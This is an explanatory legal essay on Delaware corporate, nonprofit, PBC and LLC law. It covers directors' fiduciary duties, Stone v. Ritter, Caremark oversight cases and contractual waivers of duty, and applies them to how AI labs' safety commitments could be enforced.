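# Delaware Fiduciary Duties, Contract and the Charters of Public-Benefit AI Labs

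## Directors' duties and the documents that govern an AI lab

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), are Delaware companies that name a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2023 Anthropic said that the purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the document filed with the state to create a company, was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Both have also made narrower safety promises, such as tests that a model must pass before release.

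If a lab breaks one of these promises, whether anyone has a legal claim under its governing document depends on what the company's directors owe and to whom, and on which document contains the promise. Delaware law settles much of both questions, because most large American companies incorporate there, wherever they are headquartered.

### Care, loyalty and the deference of courts

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the corporation or oversees those who do. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for another's benefit. According to *The Delaware Way*, an account of the law by practitioners on the state's website, directors owe two such duties, care and loyalty, to the corporation and its stockholders. The account does not include customers, employees or the general public among those owed these duties.

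The duty of care concerns how a board reaches a decision. Directors must obtain the information material to the decision and read critically what management gives them. A court will ask how long they had, what they read and whether they took expert advice. It will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do. Section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, committees or well-chosen experts. A board that relied on a favorable report from its own safety team when releasing a model would have a good defense to a duty-of-care claim, even if the report turned out to be wrong.

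The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests the board serves. Its more familiar part forbids directors to enrich themselves at the corporation's expense. The part that matters more for AI labs requires them to act in good faith, keep the corporation within its certificate and the law, and make an honest effort to monitor compliance. They may not break the law for profit. *The Delaware Way* gives environmental, labor and criminal law as examples of the rules a board must monitor. A company's own safety policy is not law, and the paper does not treat it as equivalent.

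Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted properly and seldom ask whether their decision was wise. They leave a decision alone, even one that ends badly, if a majority of the board had no conflicting interest and the directors informed themselves and acted in good faith. Directors with a conflict lose this protection and may have to prove that a transaction was fair to the corporation, although under section 144 of the General Corporation Law, informed approval by disinterested directors or stockholders can often replace that proof. On its face, the rule would protect a board's decision to release a risky model if the directors were fully briefed and none stood to gain personally.

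Section 102(b)(7) of the General Corporation Law also permits exculpation, meaning that a certificate can free directors from paying damages for breach of fiduciary duty. This covers little besides the duty of care, because directors remain liable for disloyalty, acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends and improper personal gain. Since August 2022 a certificate can protect senior officers too, though not against claims by the corporation or on its behalf. Exculpation protects only against money damages. A court can still issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop, as the National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)* notes in discussing officers.

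If a company's charter shields its directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, anyone seeking money from them has to allege more than carelessness. Tumas, Morton and Phillips described how this affected litigation in the years before 2006 in *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith*. Stock exchange rules had filled boards with independent directors, which made self-dealing harder to allege, and care claims paid nothing, so plaintiffs had good reason to argue bad faith. Delaware's courts then treated good faith as a third duty alongside care and loyalty. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court placed it within the duty of loyalty, where it remains.

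### Nonprofits, LLCs and public benefit corporations

AI labs have used three kinds of Delaware entity, and the answer to "who is owed what" differs among them.

Delaware governs nonprofit corporations under its General Corporation Law rather than a separate statute. Section 114 adapts the ordinary rules to corporations without stock, as Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses Charitable Nonstock Corporations* (2012) explains. The certificate is still the governing document and ranks above the bylaws, and it may contain the same exculpation clause. The difference is whom the directors serve. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a charitable foundation's managers must run it for its beneficiaries, and that those in control have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." In that case, which grew out of a family dispute over the foundation,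 Delaware's attorney general intervened on behalf of the public and challenged a 1985 share swap between the foundation and a company in which the foundation's directors held large stakes.

The court ruled against the attorney general. It found the swap fair and added that judges can no more second-guess a charity's facially valid decisions than those of a business. So although a charity has a narrower purpose than a business, and a public official can go to court over it, its directors get much the same deference. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, is such a charity.

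A contract called the LLC agreement governs a limited liability company (LLC), which has no certificate of incorporation and need not have a board. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, ordinary fiduciary rules apply to matters that neither the Act nor the agreement covers, so managers owe duties to the company and its members by default. The agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate those duties, but it may not eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. That covenant is a rule of contract law that fills gaps in an agreement, and it is distinct from a director's fiduciary good faith. OpenAI's for-profit arm operated under an LLC agreement until October 2025.

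The power to contract out of fiduciary duties comes from Delaware's statutes on LLCs and partnerships. It is separate from *Stone v. Ritter*, a 2006 ruling on corporate directors that reclassified good faith without abolishing it. Corporations have no power this broad, since exculpation removes liability for damages but leaves the duty in place.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation with stockholders whose certificate of incorporation names a public benefit. Its directors must balance that benefit, the interests of people whom the company materially affects and the stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI Group PBC, which has run OpenAI's business since October 2025, and Anthropic both take this form. Under section 365(b) of the General Corporation Law, the named benefit creates no duty to the people who stand to gain from it, and the directors' fiduciary duties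 still run to the corporation and its stockholders. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors belong to stockholders alone, and that the PBC form permits a board to weigh the public interest without making it answerable to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the form was too weak by itself, and gave this as its reason for adding a trust with power over board seats.

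### Where a safety commitment can sit

Suppose a lab has decided not to release any model that fails a certain test. The legal force of that commitment depends on which document the lab puts it in. The possible documents are listed below, from highest rank to lowest.

| Place | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| State statute | The legislature |
| Certificate of incorporation | The board and the stockholders together; in a nonprofit, the board alone unless the certificate requires the members' approval |
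| Bylaws | The stockholders or members; also the board, if the certificate gives it that power |
| Contract with an outside party | The company and the other party together |
| Board-adopted safety policy | The board |
| Public statement | The company, at will |

A certificate of incorporation may not contradict state law, and bylaws may not contradict either. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, for example, three directors of a foundation tried to remove their brother's wife and children as members by passing a bylaw that limited membership to directors. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the bylaw because the certificate gave existing members the right to choose new ones.

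Changing a certificate takes a board resolution and then, for most purposes, a majority of the outstanding voting stock. Section 242 of the General Corporation Law also allows a clause to be entrenched. If the certificate requires a larger vote for some action, only that larger vote can repeal the requirement. The default for nonprofits is much looser. A majority of the governing body can rewrite the certificate, including the mission, unless the certificate requires the members' consent. The directors bound by a mission may thus have the power to amend it, subject to whatever the attorney general can do under charity law. A June 2026 act of the Delaware General Assembly, *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, left these rules unchanged. It dealt with votes on share numbers and with the dissolution and revival of corporations.

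A certificate of incorporation can set safety conditions as well as name a purpose. Under section 102(d) of the General Corporation Law, most of its provisions may depend on facts outside the document, including a decision by another person or body, as long as the certificate clearly states how those facts operate. In principle, a lab's certificate could bar it from releasing any model above a certain capability until a named outside evaluator has approved the model. Stockholders and directors would then have to amend the certificate publicly to avoid the condition.

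A contract with a stockholder ranks below the certificate of incorporation, because it is unenforceable against the corporation where the two conflict. In practice, though, it can be harder to undo than a bylaw, because the board needs the stockholder's agreement and the stockholder can sue. Section 122(18) of the General Corporation Law lets a corporation promise its current or future stockholders that it will not take specified actions, or will get someone's consent first. An investor who cared about safety could bargain for a veto over certain model releases.

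A board adopts a safety policy under its general power to manage the company. It can amend or suspend the policy or make exceptions to it, and the General Corporation Law gives the policy no separate legal status. The policy has more force when someone outside the board can stop a release. The OpenAI Foundation has such a power over OpenAI Group, according to the *November Update* by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed OpenAI's restructuring.

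Public statements rank lowest among these documents. One of them, the OpenAI Charter, is a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. It is easily confused with a certificate of incorporation, which lawyers often call the "charter"; Anthropic used the word that way when it described amending its "corporate charter" to create a new class of stock. Section 104 of the General Corporation Law limits the term "certificate of incorporation" to the original certificate and the later instruments, filed under the statute, that amend or supplement it, so the term does not cover the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI could revise the OpenAI Charter without a stockholder vote, and departing from it does not breach the certificate. It may still count as evidence of what OpenAI's mission means, or of what a donor relied on when giving money.

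### A model released against policy

Suppose a lab's board has adopted a policy against releasing any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon until its safeguards pass a further test. A new model meets that description, and its safeguards fail the test. Staff report this to the directors, who understand it, discuss it for an afternoon and vote to release the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch. None of the directors has a personal stake in the decision, and they leave the policy unchanged. Who could sue, for breach of what, and for what remedy?

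In an ordinary stock corporation with an exculpation clause, a member of the public has no claim under corporate law because the directors owe that person no fiduciary duty. Someone injured by the model might sue the company under negligence or product liability law, but that claim would not come from the governing documents.

A stockholder has standing, the legal right to bring a claim, and would normally sue on the corporation's behalf, so any damages would go to the company. A care claim looks close to hopeless because the board informed itself, which brings in the business judgment rule, and exculpation bars damages in any case. The remaining claim is for breach of loyalty, on the argument that the directors acted in bad faith by knowingly disregarding a duty. Knowledge is usually the hard part to prove, but here the minutes would prove it. It would be harder to show that the directors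 had a duty to follow the policy, because they made it and could have repealed it that same morning. A court might well treat the vote as an exception to the company's own rule. The directors in the hypothetical also informed themselves, unlike the directors described in the complaint in the first *Disney* ruling, which Tumas and colleagues discuss. That complaint alleged that the directors had paid little attention to the terms on which the company hired a president, and had not reviewed the terms of the president's costly departure at all. The judge let a bad-faith claim proceed because those allegations, if true, implied that the directors knew they lacked adequate information and did not care.

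If directors voted for a release that broke the company's published policy, the legal consequences would depend on whether the same rule also appeared in another document. If a statute required the company to follow the policy, the vote would be a knowing violation of law, which exculpation does not cover. If the rule were in the certificate, the directors would be violating a document they have a duty to obey. If the certificate worded the rule as a limit on the company's powers, section 124 of the General Corporation Law would allow a stockholder to seek an injunction, the corporation to sue its directors for the loss, and the attorney general to ask a court to halt the unauthorized business. If the rule were in a contract, the other party could sue for breach and seek the remedies available under the contract's governing law. If the lab were a charity, the attorney general could argue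 that the release threatened its charitable purpose.

Timing limits all of these claims. An injunction is much less useful after the release than before it, and if the company has let outsiders download the model, no order will bring back the copies. Damages in a stockholder's suit depend on a loss to the corporation. A release that endangers strangers but earns the company a lot of money may cause no such loss until a regulator fines the company or injured people win a judgment against it.

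## Stone v. Ritter: what Delaware changed about good faith in 2006

A stockholder seeking damages from directors who had no personal stake in a decision usually has to show bad faith, because exculpation clauses in corporate charters bar damages for carelessness alone. For thirteen years before Stone v. Ritter, Delaware's courts left it unclear whether acting in bad faith breached a separate duty or was a way of breaching another one.

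The confusion began with *Cede & Co. v. Technicolor* (1993), in which the Delaware Supreme Court remarked that directors owe a "triad" of duties: care, loyalty and good faith. The remark was dictum, since the case did not depend on it. According to *Loyalty's Core Demand* (Strine, Hamermesh and colleagues, 2009), it was the first time the court had counted three duties. In 2009 Leo Strine was a judge on the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, and he later became the state's Chief Justice.

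A third duty, of good faith, offered plaintiffs a way around exculpation, and some scholars wanted courts to apply an objective standard to it. Melvin Eisenberg, a law professor, argued in 2006 that a director should count as "conscious" of disregarding a duty if a reasonable person in the same position would have known. Directors who sincerely but unreasonably believed that their company was obeying the law might then have to pay damages. An AI lab's board that honestly overrated its safety tests would have faced a serious risk of liability under such a rule.

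### From Caremark to Disney

Delaware's courts had meanwhile been deciding what directors must do about wrongdoing they don't know about, a history the Delaware Supreme Court summarized in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), a manufacturer's employees had broken antitrust law without the directors' knowledge. The court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoers.

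The Court of Chancery narrowed that holding in *Caremark* (1996), and oversight claims are now also called Caremark claims. Stockholders had sued the directors of Caremark International, a health care company, alleging that its employees paid for patient referrals in violation of federal law. The parties settled, and Chancellor William Allen had to decide whether to approve the settlement. Allen reasoned that a board may assume its employees are honest but must still make a good-faith judgment that information about legal compliance and business performance will reach it in time. The board can decide how detailed the reporting system should be. Directors would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reporting system.

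Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. He deliberately made the test demanding because he thought this probably benefited stockholders by making capable people more willing to serve on boards.

The Disney litigation produced the fullest definition of bad faith. It arose from the company's decisions to hire Michael Ovitz as president and later dismiss him with a severance package that Morris James' *Disney Ruling Affirmed* (2006) puts at $130 million. The complaint survived an early motion to dismiss, but the directors won in the Court of Chancery in August 2005, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed on June 8, 2006.

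The justices compared three kinds of conduct in a passage that appears in Open Casebook's *Duty of Good Faith*. Acting with an actual intent to do harm is plainly bad faith. Gross negligence alone, including a failure to find out material facts, is not. Deliberate neglect of a duty falls between these extremes, and the court held that it is also bad faith and cannot be exculpated. The justices drew support from section 102(b)(7), which denies exculpation for "acts or omissions not in good faith" as well as for intentional misconduct and knowing violations of law, so the first phrase had to cover something that the others did not.

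The court also approved a list of examples, without treating it as complete. Directors act in bad faith when they

- intentionally act for a purpose other than advancing the corporation's best interests;
- act with the intent to violate the law that applies to them; or
- intentionally fail to act when they know they have a duty to act.

All of these depend on what a director intended or knew. Eisenberg's objective standard was already hard to defend, because a director who misses what any competent director would have noticed is at most grossly negligent. But Disney left open, in a footnote, whether a breach of the duty of good faith could by itself make a director liable.

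### AmSouth's missed reports

The Delaware Supreme Court answered the question five months later in Stone v. Ritter, a case that arose from a Ponzi scheme run through accounts at AmSouth Bank. In August 2000, Louis Hamric and Victor Nance asked a Tennessee branch of the bank to open custodial accounts for people investing in overseas medical clinics. Nance had persuaded more than forty clients to buy promissory notes by misrepresenting the investment and its risk. The scheme came to light in March 2002, when the monthly interest payments failed to arrive.

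Federal law requires banks to report transactions they suspect involve crime. At least one AmSouth employee had suspected Hamric in 2000, but the bank did not file its reports on time. In October 2004 AmSouth agreed to pay a $40 million fine to resolve a criminal investigation. Regulators imposed another $10 million in civil penalties on the bank but did not fine its directors. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, found that the bank's compliance program "lacked adequate board and management oversight."

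William and Sandra Stone, who owned AmSouth shares, sued fifteen present and former directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. A stockholder must normally ask the board to sue before bringing such a suit. The Stones did not ask, arguing that the directors could not consider the request impartially because they faced a substantial likelihood of personal liability. AmSouth's certificate of incorporation contained an exculpation clause, so that likelihood depended on whether the complaint described bad faith.

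The Delaware Supreme Court held that it did not. The Stones conceded that no "red flags," or warnings of illegality, had reached the board. They argued that the board had no working system for catching problems, but their complaint incorporated a report by the consulting firm KPMG that described one. AmSouth had a compliance officer who briefed the board every year and led a department of nineteen people. A board committee reviewed the program quarterly, and the board had approved a written policy. The system had failed, at a cost of $50 million, but the directors had plainly tried to have one. The court wrote that the Stones were seeking "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith."

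The court then set out the test that still governs oversight claims. Directors are liable if they utterly failed to put any reporting system or controls in place, or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, which kept them from learning of problems. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not meeting their obligations.

The court held that good faith is a condition of the duty of loyalty and "does not establish an independent fiduciary duty," answering a question that *Disney* had left open. A director who acts in bad faith therefore breaches the duty of loyalty, even with nothing to gain personally. Section 102(b)(7) does not let a certificate exculpate breaches of loyalty, so the director can be personally liable for damages.

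The ruling changed the name of the duty that a director breaches by knowingly neglecting their responsibilities, but it left directors in much the same position. Such a director could not rely on an exculpation clause before or after the ruling, because the statute had always excluded acts "not in good faith" from exculpation as a separate category.

### Did the court end a duty or enlarge one?

Lawyers immediately disagreed about the ruling's effect. The day after it was issued, Delaware Litigation (2006) reported law professor Gordon Smith's view that the court "drove a stake" in the idea of a stand-alone duty of good faith. Hamilton (2007), in *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Caremark; Says Good Faith Subsidiary Duty*, concluded that good faith could no longer be an independent basis for liability.

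Others thought the court had broadened directors' duties. In *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law* (2009), Gold noted that lawyers had traditionally associated disloyalty with self-dealing. After *Stone*, directors could be disloyal without any conflict of interest, and even while sincerely trying to benefit the company. Gold's example is a director who knowingly causes a corporation to break the law to increase its profits. Calling this disloyal is odd if loyalty only means promoting someone's interests, so Gold argued that loyalty also means being "true" to the other party. On this account, loyal directors do not deceive their stockholders, break certain commitments to them or deliberately violate the law. Hill and McDonnell also saw an expansion in *Stone v. Ritter and the Expanding Duty of Loyalty* (2007). They placed cases on a continuum from care to loyalty and thought good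 faith helped courts with those in the middle, where something less than an ordinary conflict of interest has impaired a director's objectivity.

Strine and colleagues accepted *Stone*'s broad duty of loyalty but denied that it was new, calling the decision "mundane and unsurprising." They argued that Delaware's statute gives directors wide power to pursue profit by lawful means, and that loyalty had always required directors to use that power in an honest effort to advance the corporation's interests. In their view, people who wanted good faith to be a third duty saw a gap in the law only because they had narrowed loyalty to a ban on self-dealing.

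The opinion rules out the strongest version of the first reading, that *Stone* freed directors to act in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court did reject good faith as a separate duty, but in the next few sentences it said that directors with no financial or similar conflict can still breach the duty of loyalty by failing to act in good faith.

The dispute between Gold and Strine's group is closer. *Stone* quoted a 2003 Chancery decision, *Guttman v. Huang*, which had already treated good faith as part of loyalty, so the idea was at least three years old. But the Delaware Supreme Court had written in *Disney* that deliberate neglect of duty "does not involve disloyalty (as traditionally defined)." That phrase is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone had always understood loyalty to cover such neglect. Gold seems to have the better account of how the court's vocabulary changed, but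 Strine and colleagues are more persuasive about the results, since *Disney* had already made the same conduct a source of liability.

In *The Convergence of Good Faith and Oversight*, Bainbridge, Lopez and Oklan (2008) raised two worries about *Stone* that Strine and colleagues quote. A board that deliberately decides a compliance program would cost more than it is worth might lose the protection of the business judgment rule. A board that for years never thought about compliance might escape liability, since it never knowingly disregarded anything. The second worry follows from *Stone*'s reliance on knowledge, which gives a thoughtless board a better defense than a calculating one unless a court is willing to infer knowledge from how little the board did.

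### Oversight claims since 2006

For more than a decade after *Stone*, courts dismissed nearly all oversight claims at the first stage. These included claims against Citigroup's directors in 2009, after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages, and General Motors' directors in 2015, after defects in the company's cars had killed people. In both cases the board had some system for reporting risk, and the plaintiffs were really arguing that it should have been better.

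The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a plaintiff could get past that stage. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through its plants, and three people died in the 2015 outbreak. The complaint alleged that the company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, and that management knew of the problem. None of this appeared in the board's minutes. The only relevant item before the recall was a report that an outside audit "went well." The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

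The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. Chief Justice Strine, writing for the court, answered that this showed only that managers were following some of the rules, not that the *board* was monitoring anything. Directors have wide discretion over how to monitor, but they must "try" to have some monitoring at board level. When a risk is central to the business, as food safety is to an ice cream company, a court may infer bad faith if the board made no effort to monitor it. That inference partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about the thoughtless board.

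*Marchand* decided only that the suit could proceed. The trial, held in early 2026, was the first on an oversight claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). It ended in late March. A few days later, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win, although their testimony about Blue Bell's reporting system had surprised the judge.

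Claims about physical safety have had mixed results since *Marchand*. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a suit proceed against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the parties settled that year for one of the largest sums ever paid in a derivative case. In *City of Detroit Police Fire Ret. Sys. v. Hamrock* (2022), however, the court dismissed a suit over gas explosions in Massachusetts. The plaintiff argued that the energy company NiSource's board had no system for overseeing pipeline safety, which was "mission critical," but the plaintiff's own allegations and documents showed the board attending to it.

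In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. Stockholders had alleged that David Fairhurst, who ran human resources at McDonald's, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and committed harassment himself. Under the ruling, an officer must make a good-faith effort to gather the information needed for the job, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. The duty normally covers only the officer's own area, although an especially serious warning sign in another area might also require the officer to report it. As with directors, officers are liable for failing in this duty only if they acted in bad faith.

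The 2025 ruling on Teligent, a bankrupt maker of generic drugs, shows how the duty of oversight differs among people at the same company. The Delaware Court of Chancery described a company with no structure for reporting to the board on its compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules. The law firm Sidley (2026) reported that the claim that the directors had no adequate system survived, but the claim that they ignored red flags did not. Claims also went forward against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who allegedly kept known regulatory problems from the board. The court dismissed the chief financial officer from the case because drug compliance was not among that officer's core responsibilities, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

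These rulings would seem to cover a head of safety at an AI lab. If that officer knew a model was breaking a safety law and hid it from the board, a stockholder would have a plausible claim against the officer even if the directors had done nothing wrong.

### Breaking the law and taking a risk

On August 13, 2026, Justice Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Supreme Court, sitting as a trial judge in the Court of Chancery, dismissed the whole of a second oversight suit against Boeing's leaders. The suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, arose from a flight in January 2024 on which a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to reach faulty rivets and had not put them back. A later federal audit identified 97 alleged breaches of manufacturing rules.

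The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) noted that since the crashes the board had overhauled its supervision of aircraft safety and created an aerospace safety committee. Yim, Cohen and Weiden describe in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* how these changes helped the defense. The committee's members were independent and had expertise in fields such as engineering and aviation, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. The plaintiffs drew on the resulting reports for 95 pages of allegations, treating almost every update as a warning the directors had ignored. Zurn reasoned that "[i]f everything is a red flag, then nothing is," and thought the plaintiffs' approach would turn careful reporting into evidence of disloyalty.

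Under Zurn's approach, a warning counts as a red flag only if the directors saw it and learned from it that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm. It must make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and it must concern misconduct close to what eventually caused the damage. Routine business risks do not count. One of the plaintiffs' better examples involved "stamping," in which workers certify that a manufacturing step is complete. Directors learned from reports in 2022 and 2023 that the company had failed to comply with stamping rules for years. Management also reported on its efforts to fix this, which had little success, and Zurn held that the reports did not show that the board needed to step in.

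So a board can know about violations of law and still act in good faith if it is trying to end them, but it may not choose to break the law. Yim and colleagues contrast *Boeing* with *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), in which the directors of Regions Bank learned of illegal practices but took a year and a half to stop them. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick read the complaint to mean that they had delayed on purpose, to give the bank time to replace the revenue it would lose, and that was enough to infer bad faith.

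The two decisions differ in tone as well as facts. Yim and colleagues think *Boeing* signals a return to skepticism about oversight claims, while Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) presents it as a welcome reaffirmation of long-standing law at a time when other states are trying to attract Delaware's corporations. Both decisions are trial-court rulings on the adequacy of a complaint, so the Delaware Supreme Court could still prefer either approach. Under both, deliberately keeping the company in violation of the law for revenue is disloyal.

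A board that takes a lawful business risk is much safer from liability. Citigroup's directors could let the bank make disastrous mortgage investments because boards are meant to decide how much risk to accept in pursuit of profit. The Court of Chancery applied similar reasoning in 2026 to B. Riley Financial, which had invested in a company whose principal was later accused of misconduct. According to Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith*, the court explained that directors must oversee compliance inside their own company but have no duty to detect wrongdoing by third parties. An AI lab would probably cite that ruling if criminals misused its model, although a customer using the lab's own product is rather different from an investment target.

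Delaware treats law and risk differently because directors owe loyalty to the corporation, which has authority to pursue profit only by lawful means. Danger to outsiders enters the analysis when a law forbids the conduct or when the danger threatens the corporation itself. This distinction can look arbitrary, since a lawful decision may endanger far more people than an unlawful one.

### The release vote under *Stone*

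In the earlier hypothetical, fully briefed directors release a model that failed a test in the company's own safety policy. Under *Disney*'s examples, the vote is probably not in bad faith if no statute requires the test. Getting ahead of a competitor is a corporate purpose, and the vote breaks no law. The remaining example is knowingly neglecting a duty, and a policy the board can suspend is a weak basis for finding one. After *Boeing*, the directors' lawyers would describe the vote as a response to a reported risk, and a court would likely defer to it.

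A stockholder's best reply might come from Gold's point about broken commitments. If the company had assured investors, when selling them shares, that it would never release a model that failed the test, the vote would begin to look like a betrayal of the stockholders. The argument would be much weaker if the assurance appeared only in a public blog post, or if the policy allowed the company to change it. Telling investors that the model had passed would be far worse for the directors, because lying to stockholders is disloyal whatever the motive.

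Now suppose that a statute forbids the release, or requires the company to follow its published policy, as California's SB 53 does for the largest AI developers. If the directors know this and still vote the same way, they have acted with intent to violate the law, which is *Disney*'s second example, even if they expected the release to be profitable and none of them gained personally. But if counsel had advised in good faith that the statute did not cover this model, the directors would have a strong defense even if counsel was wrong, because they would have misread the law without intending to break it.

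The *Regions Bank* decision matters if the directors discover the violation only after release. They would have some time to investigate and find a remedy. If the minutes showed that they kept an unlawful model on sale for six months because its replacement was not ready to earn money, they would be in much the same position as the bank's directors.

*Marchand* would apply to a lab whose board never arranged to hear about safety tests. Product safety is central to a company that sells little besides AI models, as it was to Blue Bell, which sold little besides ice cream. The analogy is imperfect because food safety is heavily regulated, and Blue Bell's directors had failed to monitor compliance with existing rules. It is less certain whether a board must also monitor grave risks that no statute addresses. A plaintiff could cite the court's description of the duty in *Marchand* as covering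 a corporation's "operational viability" as well as its legal compliance. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

Where the safety policy is voluntary, directors who hear that a model failed its test, discuss the matter and release it anyway are better protected than directors who never asked for the results. The law of oversight gives a lab's board good reason to set up a safety committee and read its reports, but much less reason to act on the findings. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to set up such a committee, read its reports and keep a record of having done so.

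For a lab organized as a corporation, the 2006 ruling changed little. A stockholder can no longer plead a breach of good faith as a separate claim and must present it as a breach of the duty of loyalty, with facts suggesting that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. The ruling did not give the public any rights, make a voluntary safety policy binding, or let a corporation remove the duty of loyalty by agreement, as an LLC can. If the lab is a public benefit corporation, section 365(c) of the General Corporation Law has its own rule, which favors the directors, about when a failure to balance the competing interests counts as bad faith.

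## Delaware LLCs and partnerships: replacing duties with contract terms

Delaware lets both LLCs and limited partnerships remove fiduciary duties by agreement. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners put in money but have little say. Most of the important rulings concern partnerships, but the two statutes use nearly the same words.

### The 2004 amendments

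Before 2004, Delaware's LLC and limited partnership statutes let an agreement expand or restrict fiduciary duties. In *Gotham Partners v. Hallwood Realty Partners* (2002), the Delaware Supreme Court observed that the power to restrict duties did not include the power to eliminate them. The General Assembly responded in 2004 by amending both statutes to let agreements also eliminate duties.

Section 18-1101(c) of the LLC Act now allows an LLC agreement to provide that a member's or manager's duties are "expanded or restricted or eliminated." The section also states a policy "to give the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract," according to FindLaw's copy, which is current to January 2026. Section 17-1101(d) of the partnership act, which Casemine reproduces, gives partners the same freedom. The only exception in both sections is that the agreement "may not eliminate the implied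 contractual covenant of good faith and fair dealing."

A neighboring subsection, 18-1101(e), covers liability rather than duty. It lets an agreement excuse managers from paying damages for breaching a fiduciary duty, or even the agreement itself, unless they violated the implied covenant in bad faith. The partnership act has a matching provision. An agreement can therefore keep a duty but remove almost all liability for breaching it, which is roughly what happened in the Boardwalk litigation described below.

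When an LLC agreement does not address fiduciary duties, the defaults are loyalty and care, which courts borrow from corporate law, as Weil's *Contractually Reimposing Fiduciary Duties in LLC Operating Agreement* explains. Members can remove these duties, but their intent to do so must be "plain and unambiguous," according to Morris James' *Chancery Addresses Whether LLC Agreement Modified or Eliminated Fiduciary Duties*, which discusses a 2021 ruling. Weil warns that even after a clear waiver, stray wording in a clause about managers' liability may bring the duties back. For example, a clause excusing managers from liability for everything except gross negligence may imply that they owe a duty of care.

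The power to *expand* duties gets less attention, but it could matter more to an AI lab with a public mission. In the earlier example of a board that releases a model against its own safety policy, a stockholder would struggle to show that the directors had any duty to follow the policy, but an LLC agreement could create that duty in one sentence.

### The corporation as a contract

The 2004 amendments fit a theory that Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor, set out in "The Corporate Contract" (1989) and in their book *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). They described a corporation as a set of voluntary arrangements among investors, managers and others. In their account, investors pay less for shares with bad terms, so founders who offer such terms bear the cost themselves. Small investors don't need to read the terms, because professional traders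 read them and everyone buys at the resulting price.

On this view, corporate law is a standard form that supplies the terms most people would have chosen if bargaining were easy, and it should let them choose others. Fiduciary duty is one of these terms. No contract can cover every decision a manager will face, so the law fills the gap with a general obligation to act for the investors. Easterbrook and Fischel saw little reason to stop investors who preferred higher returns and weaker duties.

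They took the same relaxed view of corporate purpose. Their example was a newspaper company that puts publishing first and profit second. The original investors agreed to this, and later ones bought at a price that reflected it, so none has grounds to object.

Myron Steele, Delaware's Chief Justice from 2004 to 2013, applied similar thinking to LLCs and partnerships. In a 2007 article, "Judicial Scrutiny of Fiduciary Duties in Delaware Limited Partnerships and Limited Liability Companies," Steele argued that judges should start with what the parties had agreed and resist the habit of importing corporate law. He went further in a 2009 article, arguing that people who choose these entities have chosen to govern themselves by contract, so if their agreement doesn't mention fiduciary duties, courts should apply the implied covenant but no fiduciary duties.

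Steele's second argument failed. Strine, then head of the Court of Chancery, ruled in 2012 that LLC managers owe fiduciary duties by default. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the result on other grounds and criticized Strine for deciding a question the case did not require him to decide. In 2013 the General Assembly settled the question in Strine's favor by amending section 18-1104 of the LLC Act. Delaware law does accept Steele's first argument, that clear contract language displaces fiduciary duties.

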